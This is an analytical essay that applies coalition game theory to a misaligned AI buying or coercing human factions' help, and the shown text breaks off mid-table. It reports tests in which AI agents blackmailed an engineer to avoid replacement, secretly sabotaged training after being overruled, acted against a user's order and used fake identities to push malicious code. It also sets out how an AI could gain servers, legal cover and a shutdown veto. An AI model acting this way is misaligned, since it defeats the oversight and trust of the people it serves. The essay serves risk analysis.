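# Misaligned AI as a Third Player Bidding for Human Allies

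## Why a conflict with an AI may have three sides

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers and other humans do not share, and that plans to gain influence to achieve them. A conflict with such a system could have at least three sides, although discussions often assume only two, the AI and humanity. States, companies, armies, parties and circles of insiders make their own decisions, and many of them are rivals. A misaligned AI could seek allies among them by offering money, technology, protection or an advantage over a rival in return for help or mere neutrality. The outcome would then depend partly on which humans accepted.

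Suppose an AI has escaped from the company that trained it and runs on servers in several countries. Two rival states, A and B, can contain it if they share intelligence and shut the servers down together, but neither can do so alone. The AI then offers A's government weapons designs that would end A's long military inferiority to B, and asks A to leave certain data centres on its territory running. A's ministers distrust the AI, but they also distrust B and do not know what the AI has written to B.

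Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, described such a case on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. The United States and its allies lead in AI, and an AI that has escaped human control offers governments outside that group, such as those of North Korea, Russia or China, technology that would let them catch up. In return it asks for physical infrastructure, including server farms and robots under its own control. Patel, the host, doubted that any government would be foolish enough to agree. Shulman replied that the AI could argue that it would give up little by treating its partners well afterwards, and that if one government refused, another might accept. He also pointed to the Spanish conquistadors, who overthrew the Aztec empire with forces made up mostly of local allies. The scenario and the historical analogy cannot settle whether a government would accept, but they show that a government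 could accept without being stupid and that the incentives deserve to be worked out.

### The players and the prize

A faction here means a human group that can make decisions as a single unit. A and B are factions, and so would be a company or an army that makes its own decisions. The prize is control over future resources, measured on a scale of 100, so a player who ends up with 40 decides what happens to 40 per cent of the resources.

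A coalition is a set of players who act together, and a winning coalition is one strong enough to decide the outcome. In the example, any two of the three players make a winning coalition. The human alliance is the coalition of all the human factions, here A and B, against the AI. A side payment is anything of value that a player receives for joining or staying out of a coalition, such as the weapons designs or a promised share of the prize.

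Suppose that A and B would split the prize equally if they contained the AI, and that the AI offers 60 to whichever of them will join it.

| Who acts together | A gets | B gets | The AI gets | Humans together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| A and the AI | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| B and the AI | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 |

A's reservation value is the least it will accept, which is what it expects to get if it refuses the offer. If A is certain that B will stand by the alliance, that value is 50, so A gains 10 by accepting an offer of 60, while humans as a whole lose 40. The AI can be generous because any deal that leaves it with something is better than the nothing it would get against a united alliance. B can also bid for A, but with three players of this kind, every division is vulnerable to some counter-offer (in game theory terms, the core is empty).

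The figures are invented and rest on three simplifications: the outcome is certain once a winning coalition forms, A believes the AI's promise, and the fighting destroys nothing. But the conflict of interest would remain under most changes to the figures, because a faction compares the AI's offer with its own share of a human victory, while the loss to humans as a whole includes everything that B loses.

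### One per cent against ninety-nine

Paul Christiano (2019) carefully defended the opposite expectation, that a human majority should keep its position in such a contest, in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He supposed that unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control 99 per cent. One might hope, he wrote, that at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources would then end up serving human purposes, on average across possible outcomes.

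The hope rests on Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. This is the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence is influence whose use they can decide on later. "Stealing" is a game theory term that here means copying. If the unaligned AI can grow rich by trading shares, an AI that works for humans can trade the same way and earn money for them. Christiano thought that most ways of gathering resources could be copied. He added that copying works in one direction, since a minority cannot imitate strategies that depend on many others sharing the player's values.

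A theorem from Jessica Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* supports the assumption. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a share of the payoff. Shares are never negative and always add up to 1, and they may also depend on some unknown fact about the world. The game is symmetric if the players' identities make no difference, so that two players who swap actions also swap shares. Taylor proved that in a symmetric game, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure an expected total share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever the unknown fact is.

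To prove this, suppose the minority holds exactly 1/k of the players. Divide the majority into k − 1 groups of the minority's size, and let each group choose its actions by the minority's method, independently of the others. All k groups now play the same way in a game that treats them alike, so each expects the same share, 1/k. The minority gets no more than that, and the majority gets the rest. Christiano's case is k = 100, with 99 groups of humans each doing as well as the AI. If A, B and an AI are of equal size, then k = 3, and A and B together can expect at least two thirds of the prize, or about 67 out of 100.

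Taylor's proof does not require the majority to share a common plan, since the groups act separately. She noted that a large coalition may be unable to keep such a plan secret, because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. The proof does require the majority to know the minority's strategy well enough to copy it. She conceded that this is awkward outside mathematics, where the best move depends on a player's position and resources.

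Two other assumptions matter more for a conflict with several factions. The first is that the players are symmetric, so a human group with the same resources as the AI can do everything the AI can do. The second is that the coalitions are fixed before the game begins, and every player belongs to exactly one.

### What happens when a member can leave

If members can change sides, the theorem's guarantee applies to whichever coalition ends up with the majority, even if that coalition includes the AI. If A joins the AI, the two of them make up two thirds of the players, and the same proof guarantees them two thirds of the prize at B's expense.

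Taylor also constructed a symmetric game in which any majority can take almost everything. Each player names one of many options, and only those who named the most popular option share the prize. The members of a majority can agree on a random option and all name it, while outsiders can only guess. With three players and 100 options, the player left out can expect about 0.3% of the prize. A majority can thus secure at least its proportional share, and in some games nearly the whole prize.

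The guarantee can also drop abruptly. A reader of Taylor's post pointed out that a coalition just short of two thirds of the players cannot always get more than half. For example, humans who hold 67 of 100 equal places can secure two thirds of the prize, but if one of them joins the AI, the remaining 66 can be sure of only half in the least favourable games.

An AI with 1 per cent of total resources can decide a conflict between two human rivals if they are closely matched. Suppose that states A and B hold 49.5 per cent each, the AI holds the remaining 1 per cent, and the larger side wins. A and B together would beat the AI by 99 to 1, but A and the AI would beat B by 50.5 to 49.5. Any two of the three players therefore make a winning coalition, even though the AI is about fifty times weaker than either state. The AI would not have this influence if the human share were split among 99 equal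 groups, because an alliance with one of them would hold only 2 per cent, but power in the real world is more concentrated than that. The effect also disappears if A is clearly stronger than B, and few conflicts come down to adding up resources. Still, the margin between the rivals is what matters to an AI looking for allies, and the human share of the total can be a poor guide to it.

Christiano's essay lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, and two of them come close to the present problem. One, "short-term unity and coordination", is that AIs may have goals that are simpler to state and so easier to unite around, which would let them work as one bloc while humans, with their complicated and differing aims, could not. The other, "value-sensitive bargaining", is that the outcome of a negotiation may depend on what the parties value as well as on what they own. In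 a comment on the essay, Lukas Finnveden gave the example of a threat to destroy value, or even to cause extinction, used as a bargaining tool.

Christiano's reply to worries of this sort is that a large majority doesn't need to match a small minority move for move, because it can simply stop it. Rohin Shah summarises the essay similarly, saying that humans with 99 per cent of resources could coordinate to shut down any unaligned AI. It is hard to dispute that the majority would be strong enough, but its members would have to act together, and in the example A is being paid not to. Shah himself expected humans to keep their 99 per cent on the condition that they had solved alignment and "aren't infighting amongst each other".

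The AI does not win over a member of the majority with an offer in either of the two failures. Christiano came closer to this case in the comments, where he said he was particularly concerned about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time", and agreed that this probably belonged on the list. He had in mind people who misjudge the long-term future. It is harder to deal with a faction that makes no mistake and accepts the AI's offer because it would get 60 instead of 50.

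Finnveden also pointed out that Taylor's argument needs a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always another's loss, and the real world is not one. All the factions benefit if somebody contains the AI, including those that contributed nothing. He observed that small groups have less reason to contribute and may end up with a disproportionate share by leaving the work to larger ones. So if an AI only wants a faction to stay neutral, the faction may already be tempted to do so.

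Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, put a price on disunity. The opponent in their model is a human-led movement to replace human workers with AI, and it makes no offers to anyone, but the arithmetic applies to any common threat. One side consists of m parts and the other of n parts, and the second side has s times the total strength of the first. They fight one battle after another, each won battle moves the front by one part, and a side loses when all its parts have fallen. In the simplest version, with x = sm/n, the first side's chance of winning the whole conflict is

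W = (1 − x^m) / (1 − x^(m+n)),

or m/(m + n) when x equals 1. Against a single opponent of equal strength, a united side wins half the time. Split into two parts it wins about 43 per cent of the time, and split into three about 33 per cent. Against an opponent with only a quarter of its strength, splitting in two actually helps a little (86 per cent instead of 80), because the opponent has more parts to defeat. Park and Tegmark proved that complete unity is best once the threat is strong enough.

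Each part joins the larger coalition only if its own gain makes up for the drawbacks of joining. If A and B face an opponent of equal strength and victory is worth 50 to each, uniting raises their chance of winning by about 7 percentage points, which is worth 3.6 to each of them. If the drawbacks of joint command, shared secrets and the risk of betrayal outweigh that gain for either state, the alliance does not form, even if nobody has offered a bribe. Park and Tegmark also allow a member's benefit from its own side's victory to be negative. A large enough side payment makes it negative, because a faction that has sold its help to the AI loses its reward if the humans win.

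All this concerns an AI of middling strength. One that could win alone doesn't need allies, and Shah remarked that in the scenarios he usually worried about, unaligned AIs end up with most of the resources anyway. A very weak one has nothing to offer. An AI's bid succeeds only if it can give the faction something that the faction wants and cannot easily get elsewhere. The offer must also exceed the faction's reservation value, which falls as the faction loses confidence in the others. Finally, the faction must believe that the AI will keep its side of the deal. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, rejects deals with AIs because the AI would not honour them. On the podcast, Shulman also expected problems of trust, and suggested that the AI could start by handing over something whose value the faction can check for itself.

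## What an AI could offer, and what current systems have shown

Payment is only one way for an AI to get human help. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* also lists manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, and genuine promises to treat helpers better once the AIs are in charge. These methods work differently, but an AI could use several of them on the same person.

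Payments and threats can both make it rational for a faction to comply, but a payment leaves the faction better off than if the AI had never approached it, while a threat leaves it worse off. State A's reservation value in the earlier example is 50. If the AI can credibly threaten damage that would leave A with 30, an offer of 35 is enough to get A to comply, and A ends up 15 worse off than before.

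A deceived helper has not accepted an offer from the AI. A landlord who unknowingly rents a warehouse to an AI may think the tenant is an ordinary company, and the deal is reasonable given what he believes. He would probably stop if somebody told him the truth, whereas a faction that knowingly sold its help already knows it is helping an AI.

### The kinds of offer

| Offer | Who would want it | Can the AI deliver before it wins? | Can the AI take it back? | What the AI must already control |
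|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Individuals, companies, parties, poor governments | Yes | Hardly | Funds and a way to pay |
| Expert work and inventions | Companies, armies, states | Yes | Finished work no, continuing work yes | Computing power and the relevant skills |
| Military or cyber advantage | The weaker of two rivals | Yes, as designs or tools | Partly, if the buyer needs the AI for upkeep | Better methods than the rival has |
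| Protection from a rival | A threatened state or group | Yes | Yes, at any time | Working defences or forces |
| Protection from the AI itself | Anyone the AI can harm | Yes, by holding back | Yes, at any time | The means to do harm |
| Information about other factions | Any faction with a rival | Yes | No | Access to the rival's secrets |
| A place in the order after victory | Anyone who expects the AI to win | No | Yes | Nothing yet |

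Money is easy to hand over, and the recipient can spend it whatever happens to the AI. It appeals least to rich states, so an AI would have to offer them something they cannot buy.

An AI might have a lot of expert work to offer. Cold Takes estimates that the developer of the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equivalent to roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The estimate assumes that such an AI arrives around 2036, and the copies would at first be working for the developer. But even an AI that controlled a thousandth of that capacity could lend out several hundred thousand skilled workers. A recipient would keep the design of any drug they developed, while a ministry whose computer systems they ran would depend on the AI until it had staff who could take over.

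Military advantage is worth having only if the rival does not get it too, so A would want the AI to share its weapons designs with no one else. The AI would find it hard to prove that it had sent nothing to B. A's engineers would also have to understand what they were building, since Cold Takes raises the possibility of robots with back doors that let AIs take control. Cyber tools are quicker to deliver than weapons, but they stop working once the rival fixes the weakness they exploit.

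If an AI protects a faction from a rival, the faction is safe only while the AI keeps choosing to defend it. This gives the AI continuing leverage that it would not have after a gift of money. An AI can also offer a faction protection from the AI itself. This can be a threat, as when the AI creates a danger in order to bargain over removing it. The offer is closer to a reward if the AI was going to fight everyone anyway and will spare those who stay out. The faction may be unable to tell which kind of offer it faces.

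The AI can copy information about other factions with almost no effort, and it can sell B's secrets to A and A's to B. A can check part of what it receives against its own intelligence, but the AI could mix forged messages with real ones. The exchange also shows A that the AI can read B's secrets, and A may suspect that the AI can read its own.

The AI's largest offer could be a place in the order that follows its victory, because it would be promising a share of what it has yet to win. Making the promise takes no resources up front, so the AI could make it to many factions at once. The offer's value depends entirely on whether the AI would keep its promise after winning.

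### What the AI would want in return

An AI needs computers that humans will not switch off. Cold Takes points out that humans who recognised the danger could attack or shut down the few sites that held most of the servers. Human allies could rent servers and buy property for the AI. Because the property would officially belong to humans, the authorities might struggle to detect the danger and respond.

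An AI also needs legal cover. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) explains that an AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, has no legal identity. Any contract it makes must belong to somebody else, such as the developer, the account owner or the platform. To lease a building, an AI therefore needs a person or company whose name can go on the lease.

AI systems also need people to build and repair things, so those people have labour to sell. That need would end with "self-sufficient AI", which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* as having the factories, mines and robots to keep growing without human labour.

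An AI might also want less visible things, such as access to a laboratory, a network or its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or silence from an employee who has noticed something odd. If the other factions cannot act without the seller, the AI might want the seller to veto joint human action. In the example, A can protect the AI without openly helping it, just by withholding consent to a joint shutdown. A can explain its refusal to B as caution or a concern for sovereignty.

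What a human ally can supply depends on its size. An individual can supply labour, a signature or silence, usually for money, but can rarely block a response by states. A group of insiders in a company or an army can supply access, and it can keep a secret better than a large organisation can. Its members may want money, but may also want to defeat a rival group in the same organisation. They risk prison if exposed, so the AI would have to offer enough to make up for that risk.

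A state can offer territory, legal cover under its own laws, armed protection and a veto. Cold Takes mentions a deal with a government to defend a piece of land, and suggests that outsiders might hesitate to attack a well-armed AI headquarters, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. A state can also send in the police if the AI breaks its word, at least until the AI is strong enough to resist them. But a state acts through people, so an AI that cannot offer enough to win over the state might still be able to bribe a minister. The minister would trade the state's veto for a private reward that may be far smaller than the state's loss.

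### Sable, a fictional AI with human helpers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, tell the story of an AI called Sable in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable copies itself out of the company that made it. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, it then befriends isolated people, works through human proxies on social media and earns wages by posing as a remote freelancer. It also bribes researchers, gives criminal organisations sophisticated tools, influences lobbyists and has a human intermediary install robots in a remote barn.

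The bribes are payments, and so are the tools if the criminals give something in return. The freelancer's employers are deceived. Later in the story, Sable causes a pandemic that gives people cancer, and humanity devotes every available AI chip to Sable-mini, a smaller model that can design a cure for each patient. Sable had wanted a disease that let it choose whom to save. It is offering protection from itself, but people do not know that it made the disease, so they have not knowingly struck a bargain with it.

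In SuperSummary's account, Sable makes no deal with any state or party, and a real AI might also prefer to work in secret. Small payments to people who do not know who employs them can buy labour and equipment, but they cannot easily buy a state's veto. The story is fictional, and If Anyone Builds It's *Why did you pick this setup?* describes it as an illustration of one route among many, chosen partly because a story set close to the present is easier to write.

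### Persuasion

An AI must present its offer well, and there is good evidence that current systems can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again.

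The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems beat them by a further 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. This coaching narrowed the gap from 6.0 to 4.1 points when each study is analysed separately. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. The AI then made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, which suggests that its advantage came from how much information it could supply.

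Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

Listeners were poor judges of accuracy. In the experiments on opinion, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought it had lied (a correlation of 0.05). The participants had no analysts to check an AI's claims, as a government would have. They were also paid volunteers with little at stake, and none of the human persuaders were experienced negotiators or politicians.

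The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. If A has to tolerate the AI's data centres for a year, one persuasive conversation will probably not be enough. The AI would need to keep talking to A's ministers or keep paying them.

### Pressure, leaks and blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests of whether AI agents would turn against their employers. It put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, an agent learns that the engineer about to replace it is having an affair, which it can threaten to reveal. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic reported that in at least some cases, models from every developer resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail or leaking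 sensitive information to competitors when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Anthropic knew of no such case outside tests at the time, according to text reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

The blackmail is a threat, since the engineer is no better off than if they had never met the agent. The leaks are closer to side payments because a competitor receives something of value, although the competitor had not agreed to do anything in return.

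Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports a blackmail rate in this test of up to 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and zero for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5. In one training experiment, examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, while examples that also included the model's ethical reasoning lowered it to 3 per cent. But Anthropic warned that its audits could not rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

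Later tests found other failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) tested models from six developers in simulated jobs. In one scenario, a team is about to train a model in a way that would remove some of its ability to report on itself, and the agent has already objected and been overruled. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another 8. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in 1 of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did so in a combined 200 runs.

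In another scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found that its user, a company founder, was hiding a payment to himself. In one run it sent facts from his files to a lawyer and later warned his investors, although he had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues also describe agents that coached people to disclose confidential information. An AI that passes secrets between people who distrust one another is doing part of what a misaligned AI would do with rival factions, even if its aim here was to expose fraud. The researchers were looking for failures, and they caution that 20 runs are too few to rank the models. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini remarked that the situation might be a test.

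In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found similar behaviour directed at real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber security exercise run 122 times with seven models, which had open internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

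The agent used deception and pressure, not payment. AISI concluded that it was trying to complete its assigned task. In some runs, faulty instructions had made the task look impossible unless the agent exceeded its limits. AISI could not say to what extent the agent believed the people were real. The closest thing to a proposed alliance was another agent's public messages offering to collaborate with other AI agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

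Lynch and colleagues report that a coding agent known as MJ Rathbun put pressure on a real person outside any test. After a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected the agent's contribution, it published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

### Hiring people

AI agents have also paid people on a small scale. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 to Truth Terminal, an AI that posts on social media. It said it would spend some of the money on computing and "pay some humans to help me out", according to Know Your Meme's *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000*. Some observers questioned how independent it was of its creator, Andy Ayrey, who acknowledged curating its announcements.

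On 1 February 2026, two software developers launched RentAHuman, a marketplace for such work. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* reports that people list their skills and hourly rates, AI agents can hire them, and payment arrives in cryptocurrency after the job. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, one AI offered $100 for someone to hold up a sign saying an AI had paid for it. The site later carried more than 11,000 job advertisements, and Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that an agent helping to run a convention detected that the beer was running low and paid a human to deliver more.

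It is less clear how many of these employers were AIs acting alone. Gizmodo's *Rent-a-Human Site Lets AI Agents Hire an IRL Set of Opposable Thumbs* doubted that agents had created the tasks on their own, and counted about a thousand people looking for work for each one offering it. It also found that the sign-holding job was a competition that paid only three entrants. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. Still, the number of people who signed up suggests that an AI would have little trouble finding someone to do an odd job, especially one that looked harmless.

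None of these reports documents an AI making a deal with a party, army, government or other political faction. The people who took paid work sold small services as individuals, and the software maintainers who faced pressure were offered no payment. These cases are weak evidence about what factions would do, because the AI systems involved had no territory, weapons or large fortune to offer. A faction that made such a deal would also have good reason to keep it secret.

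## How three players bargain when any two can win

In the opening example, any two of state A, state B and the AI can take the whole prize of 100. Game theorists call this the three-player majority game. The winning pair can divide the prize as it likes. All three can also agree on a division, but the prize is still 100. The simplest version assumes the players keep their agreements and each cares only about its own share.

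### Why no division is safe

The core of a game is the set of divisions that no group of players can improve on by leaving and acting together. Suppose the majority game had such a division, giving a to A, b to B and c to the AI. A and B can get 100 by acting together, so they would leave unless a + b came to at least 100. By the same reasoning, a + c and b + c must each come to at least 100. Adding the conditions gives

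2(a + b + c) ≥ 300,

so the three shares would have to total at least 150. The prize is only 100, which is why the core is empty.

The offers can even form a cycle. In the following sequence, each offer gives both partners in the new deal more than they had before.

| Offer | A gets | B gets | The AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B start with an equal split | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| The AI offers A 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
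| B offers the AI 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| A offers B 60 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| The AI offers A 45 | 45 | 0 | 55 |
| B offers A 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

After five offers the players are back where they began. Something other than the offers has to end the bargaining, such as a deadline, losses from delay, or an irreversible act like shutting down the data centres.

Bargaining among three can also end in war. In the usual bargaining model, two states should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting if they are well informed and can commit to keeping it. Gallop (2016), in *More Dangerous Than Dyads*, argued that this depends on there being exactly two players. In his three-player game, war can be an equilibrium (an outcome that no player can improve on by changing only its own choices) even when no player has secrets and all can make binding commitments.

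### Where the bargaining might settle

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory as a field, looked for a set of divisions that players might come to regard as normal. They called a set stable if it meets two conditions. First, no winning coalition can make all its members better off by switching from one division in the set to another. Second, for every division outside the set, some winning coalition can make all its members better off by switching to a division inside it.

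In the majority game, the divisions (50, 50, 0), (50, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50) form a stable set. Moving from one of them to another benefits only one player, who cannot force the change alone. In any other division, at least two players get less than 50, and those two would rather pair up and split the prize equally. The AI could still tempt A away from a 50–50 alliance with B by offering A 60, but B could then offer the AI 50 instead of the 40 it had kept. A would then get nothing, so A may turn down the 60 if it foresees this.

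One of the game's other stable sets consists of all the divisions that give the AI nothing. If A accepts 60 from the AI, A and B can both do better by giving A 70 and B 30, and the humans can respond similarly to any deal that gives the AI a share. So a human custom of never dealing with an AI would be consistent with everybody's interests once people expected each other to follow it. Unfortunately, a custom by which A and the AI always shut out B would be just as consistent, because all three players have identical positions in the game.

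The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, measures what a player's position is worth on average. It is calculated as if the players joined a coalition one at a time, in random order, and the player who turned a losing coalition into a winning one took the whole prize. In the majority game, that is always the second player to join. Each player comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each position is worth a third of the prize. Strength makes no difference as long as any two players can win, so an AI with 1 per cent of the resources is in as good a position as either of two evenly matched states.

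A deal between two players need not resemble that average. David Baron and John Ferejohn replaced free bargaining with fixed rules in their 1989 model of legislatures. A random draw picks one player to propose a division, and the players vote on it. If a majority rejects it, there is another draw, but the delay reduces the value of the prize to a fraction δ of what it was. Patient players have a δ close to 1.

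Before the draw, the players are in identical positions, so each expects a third of the prize. A player who rejects a proposal can therefore expect a third of the prize in the next round, worth δ/3 today. The proposer needs only one other vote, buys it for δ/3 and keeps the rest. For n players (an odd number), *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2011), a set of notes on the model, gives the proposer's share as

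1 − δ(n − 1) / (2n).

When all three players are fully patient, the proposer keeps two thirds of the total, one partner gets one third and the third player gets nothing. Impatience helps the proposer. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, the proposer keeps 70% and the partner gets 30%.

An AI that happened to propose first would therefore need to offer A only 33. In the opening example, A could refuse and still count on 50, but in Baron and Ferejohn's game, refusing only leads to another random draw for who proposes, which A may lose.

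An AI can probably write proposals faster than a ministry can, but the advantage may be modest. Suppose the players are fully patient and the AI makes half of all proposals, while A and B make a quarter each. By the same method, the AI still expects only a third of the prize. It keeps two thirds whenever it proposes, but A and B always choose each other when they propose. The AI's expected share rises above a third only if it makes more than half of the proposals. If it makes 60 per cent of them, it expects about 43 per cent of the prize.

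These results assume that players ignore earlier rounds. Without this assumption, players in larger groups could support many other divisions by punishing anyone who departed from an agreed one. *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* objects that the players would then need to know the complete bargaining history, and that a player who gained nothing by punishing might not bother. This objection is more serious for a legislature with changing members than for two states and an AI, which would all keep records.

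People in experiments partly follow the model. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) found that proposers took a larger share than their partners. When members had to vote on a proposal without amending it, they also moved towards forming coalitions just large enough to win. But the size of these effects differed from the model's predictions in important ways, so the 67–33 split is a better guide to who has the advantage than to the exact shares.

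### How unequal strength changes the choice of partner

A player may care about its partner's strength as well as the terms of the deal. In 1956, the sociologist Theodore Caplow assumed that a stronger player can control a weaker one and will try to, and that each player wants to control as many others as possible. He also assumed that a coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths. Shenoy (1978) formalized the theory in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* and reached almost the same predictions.

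Caplow's reasoning suggests that an AI with 1 per cent of the resources would be a popular partner for two equal states, A and B. If A joins B, it gets an ally it cannot control. If A joins the AI, A controls the AI because A is stronger, and controls B because the coalition wins. B can reason the same way, so the weak player, in Caplow's words, "will be welcomed as an ally" by either state.

If the AI is stronger than either state but weaker than both together, Caplow's theory predicts that two equal states will unite against it, since each would be the junior partner in a coalition with the AI. If state A is stronger than state B, however, the theory predicts that B will ally with either A or the AI. A prefers B as a partner because it could control B, whereas the AI would control A. The AI also wants B, and Caplow's assumptions do not determine which offer B will accept. An AI in this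 position would do well to approach the weaker state.

History gives Caplow some support. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* examines three periods in which three powers dominated a region, one in the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC and two in East Asia in the third and sixth centuries AD. It claims that the two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest, and that when one power suddenly declines, the other two have a strong incentive to race to prey on it. Three periods are a small sample, and all the powers were human states.

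William Gamson, another sociologist, proposed in 1961 that each member of a winning coalition receives a share in proportion to the strength it contributes. Suppose A has a strength of 45, B 35 and the AI 20, so any two can beat the third. Gamson's rule would divide the prize of 100 as follows.

| Winning coalition | Combined strength | Division of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80 | A 56, B 44 |
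| A and the AI | 65 | A 69, the AI 31 |
| B and the AI | 55 | B 64, the AI 36 |

A and B would each rather partner with the AI than with each other, because the AI contributes less and so would take a smaller share. The AI prefers B to A for the same reason. B and the AI therefore choose each other and leave out A, the strongest player.

It is not obvious why the AI should settle for 36. B cannot win without a partner, and A would demand a larger share, so the AI could hold out for closer to half. Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001) offer one justification for proportional shares. In their model, which is close to Baron and Ferejohn's, voters have different weights. Several light voters can typically replace a heavy one, so competition keeps each voter's power in proportion to its weight. With only three players, there are no spare light voters to provide that competition. Still, an AI could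 choose to ask for little, since that would make it a more attractive ally.

Both theories can mislead a faction that considers only the first victory. Suppose that B and the AI defeat A and that no one can then enforce their agreement. B has a strength of 35 and the AI 20, so B could turn on the AI and take its share. An AI that foresaw this would be better off leaving A in place. The same reasoning applies to a human faction, which has most reason to refuse an alliance if it expects to be the weaker partner after the fighting. If no player is stronger than the other two combined, the weaker member of any unequal pair has a reason to refuse, and all three may leave each other alone.

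That conclusion depends on how the players expect their strengths to change. A state that allies with a weak AI because it expects to control it is also betting that the AI will stay weak, even though the territory and computers the state provides would help the AI grow stronger.

William Riker's size principle, from his 1962 book *The Theory of Political Coalitions*, holds that players form coalitions no larger than they need to win. Chicago Policy Review's *How Should We Understand Alliance Formation in a Multilateral World?* explains that this is because each additional member leaves the others a smaller share of a fixed benefit. A coalition should therefore stop inviting allies who add little or nothing to its chance of winning.

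This could be dangerous for an alliance meant to include all of humanity. Suppose three human factions each have a strength of 30 and the AI has 10. Any two factions can defeat everyone else by 60 to 40. If all three share the prize equally, each gets a third, but two could get half each by excluding the other. The excluded faction would then have nothing to lose by listening to the AI. Together they would still be too weak to win, but they would need only one more faction. But when victory is uncertain, the third faction's help may be worth its share, and a cautious alliance would keep that faction in.

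Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, traced the problem with Riker's argument to the assumption that coalition agreements are enforceable. Wagner also found that a greater ability to make binding agreements may make an international system less stable. A treaty that A could not break would hold the human alliance together if A signed it with B, but break the alliance if A signed it with the AI.

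### When the human alliance can outbid the AI

In the majority game, every pair can win the same prize. In practice, an alliance of humans might be worth more than a coalition between one faction and the AI, for example because a war between human states would destroy part of the prize. The alliance might then be able to resist any offer from the AI. The condition for this, worked out below, follows arithmetically from the definition of the core and does not come from a published source.

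Suppose an alliance between human factions 1 and 2 is worth h to its members, the AI and faction 1 can get w1 together, and the AI and faction 2 can get w2. If the AI insists on keeping at least m for itself, it can offer at most w1 − m to faction 1 and w2 − m to faction 2. If either figure is negative, the AI has nothing to offer that faction and the bid counts as zero.

The alliance is safe if it can give each faction at least as much as the AI could. It has h to divide, so a safe division exists only if

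(w1 − m) + (w2 − m) ≤ h.

The AI needs to win over only one faction, while the alliance has to satisfy both at once. Both bids therefore appear on the left, although the AI would never have to honor both.

Suppose h is 100, and w1 and w2 are both 80 because a victory by the AI and one faction would destroy a fifth of the prize. The condition becomes 2(80 − m) ≤ 100, so the alliance is safe if m is at least 30.

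| The AI keeps at least (m) | Its best offer to either faction | Both offers added together | Can the alliance hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 160 | No |
| 20 | 60 | 120 | No |
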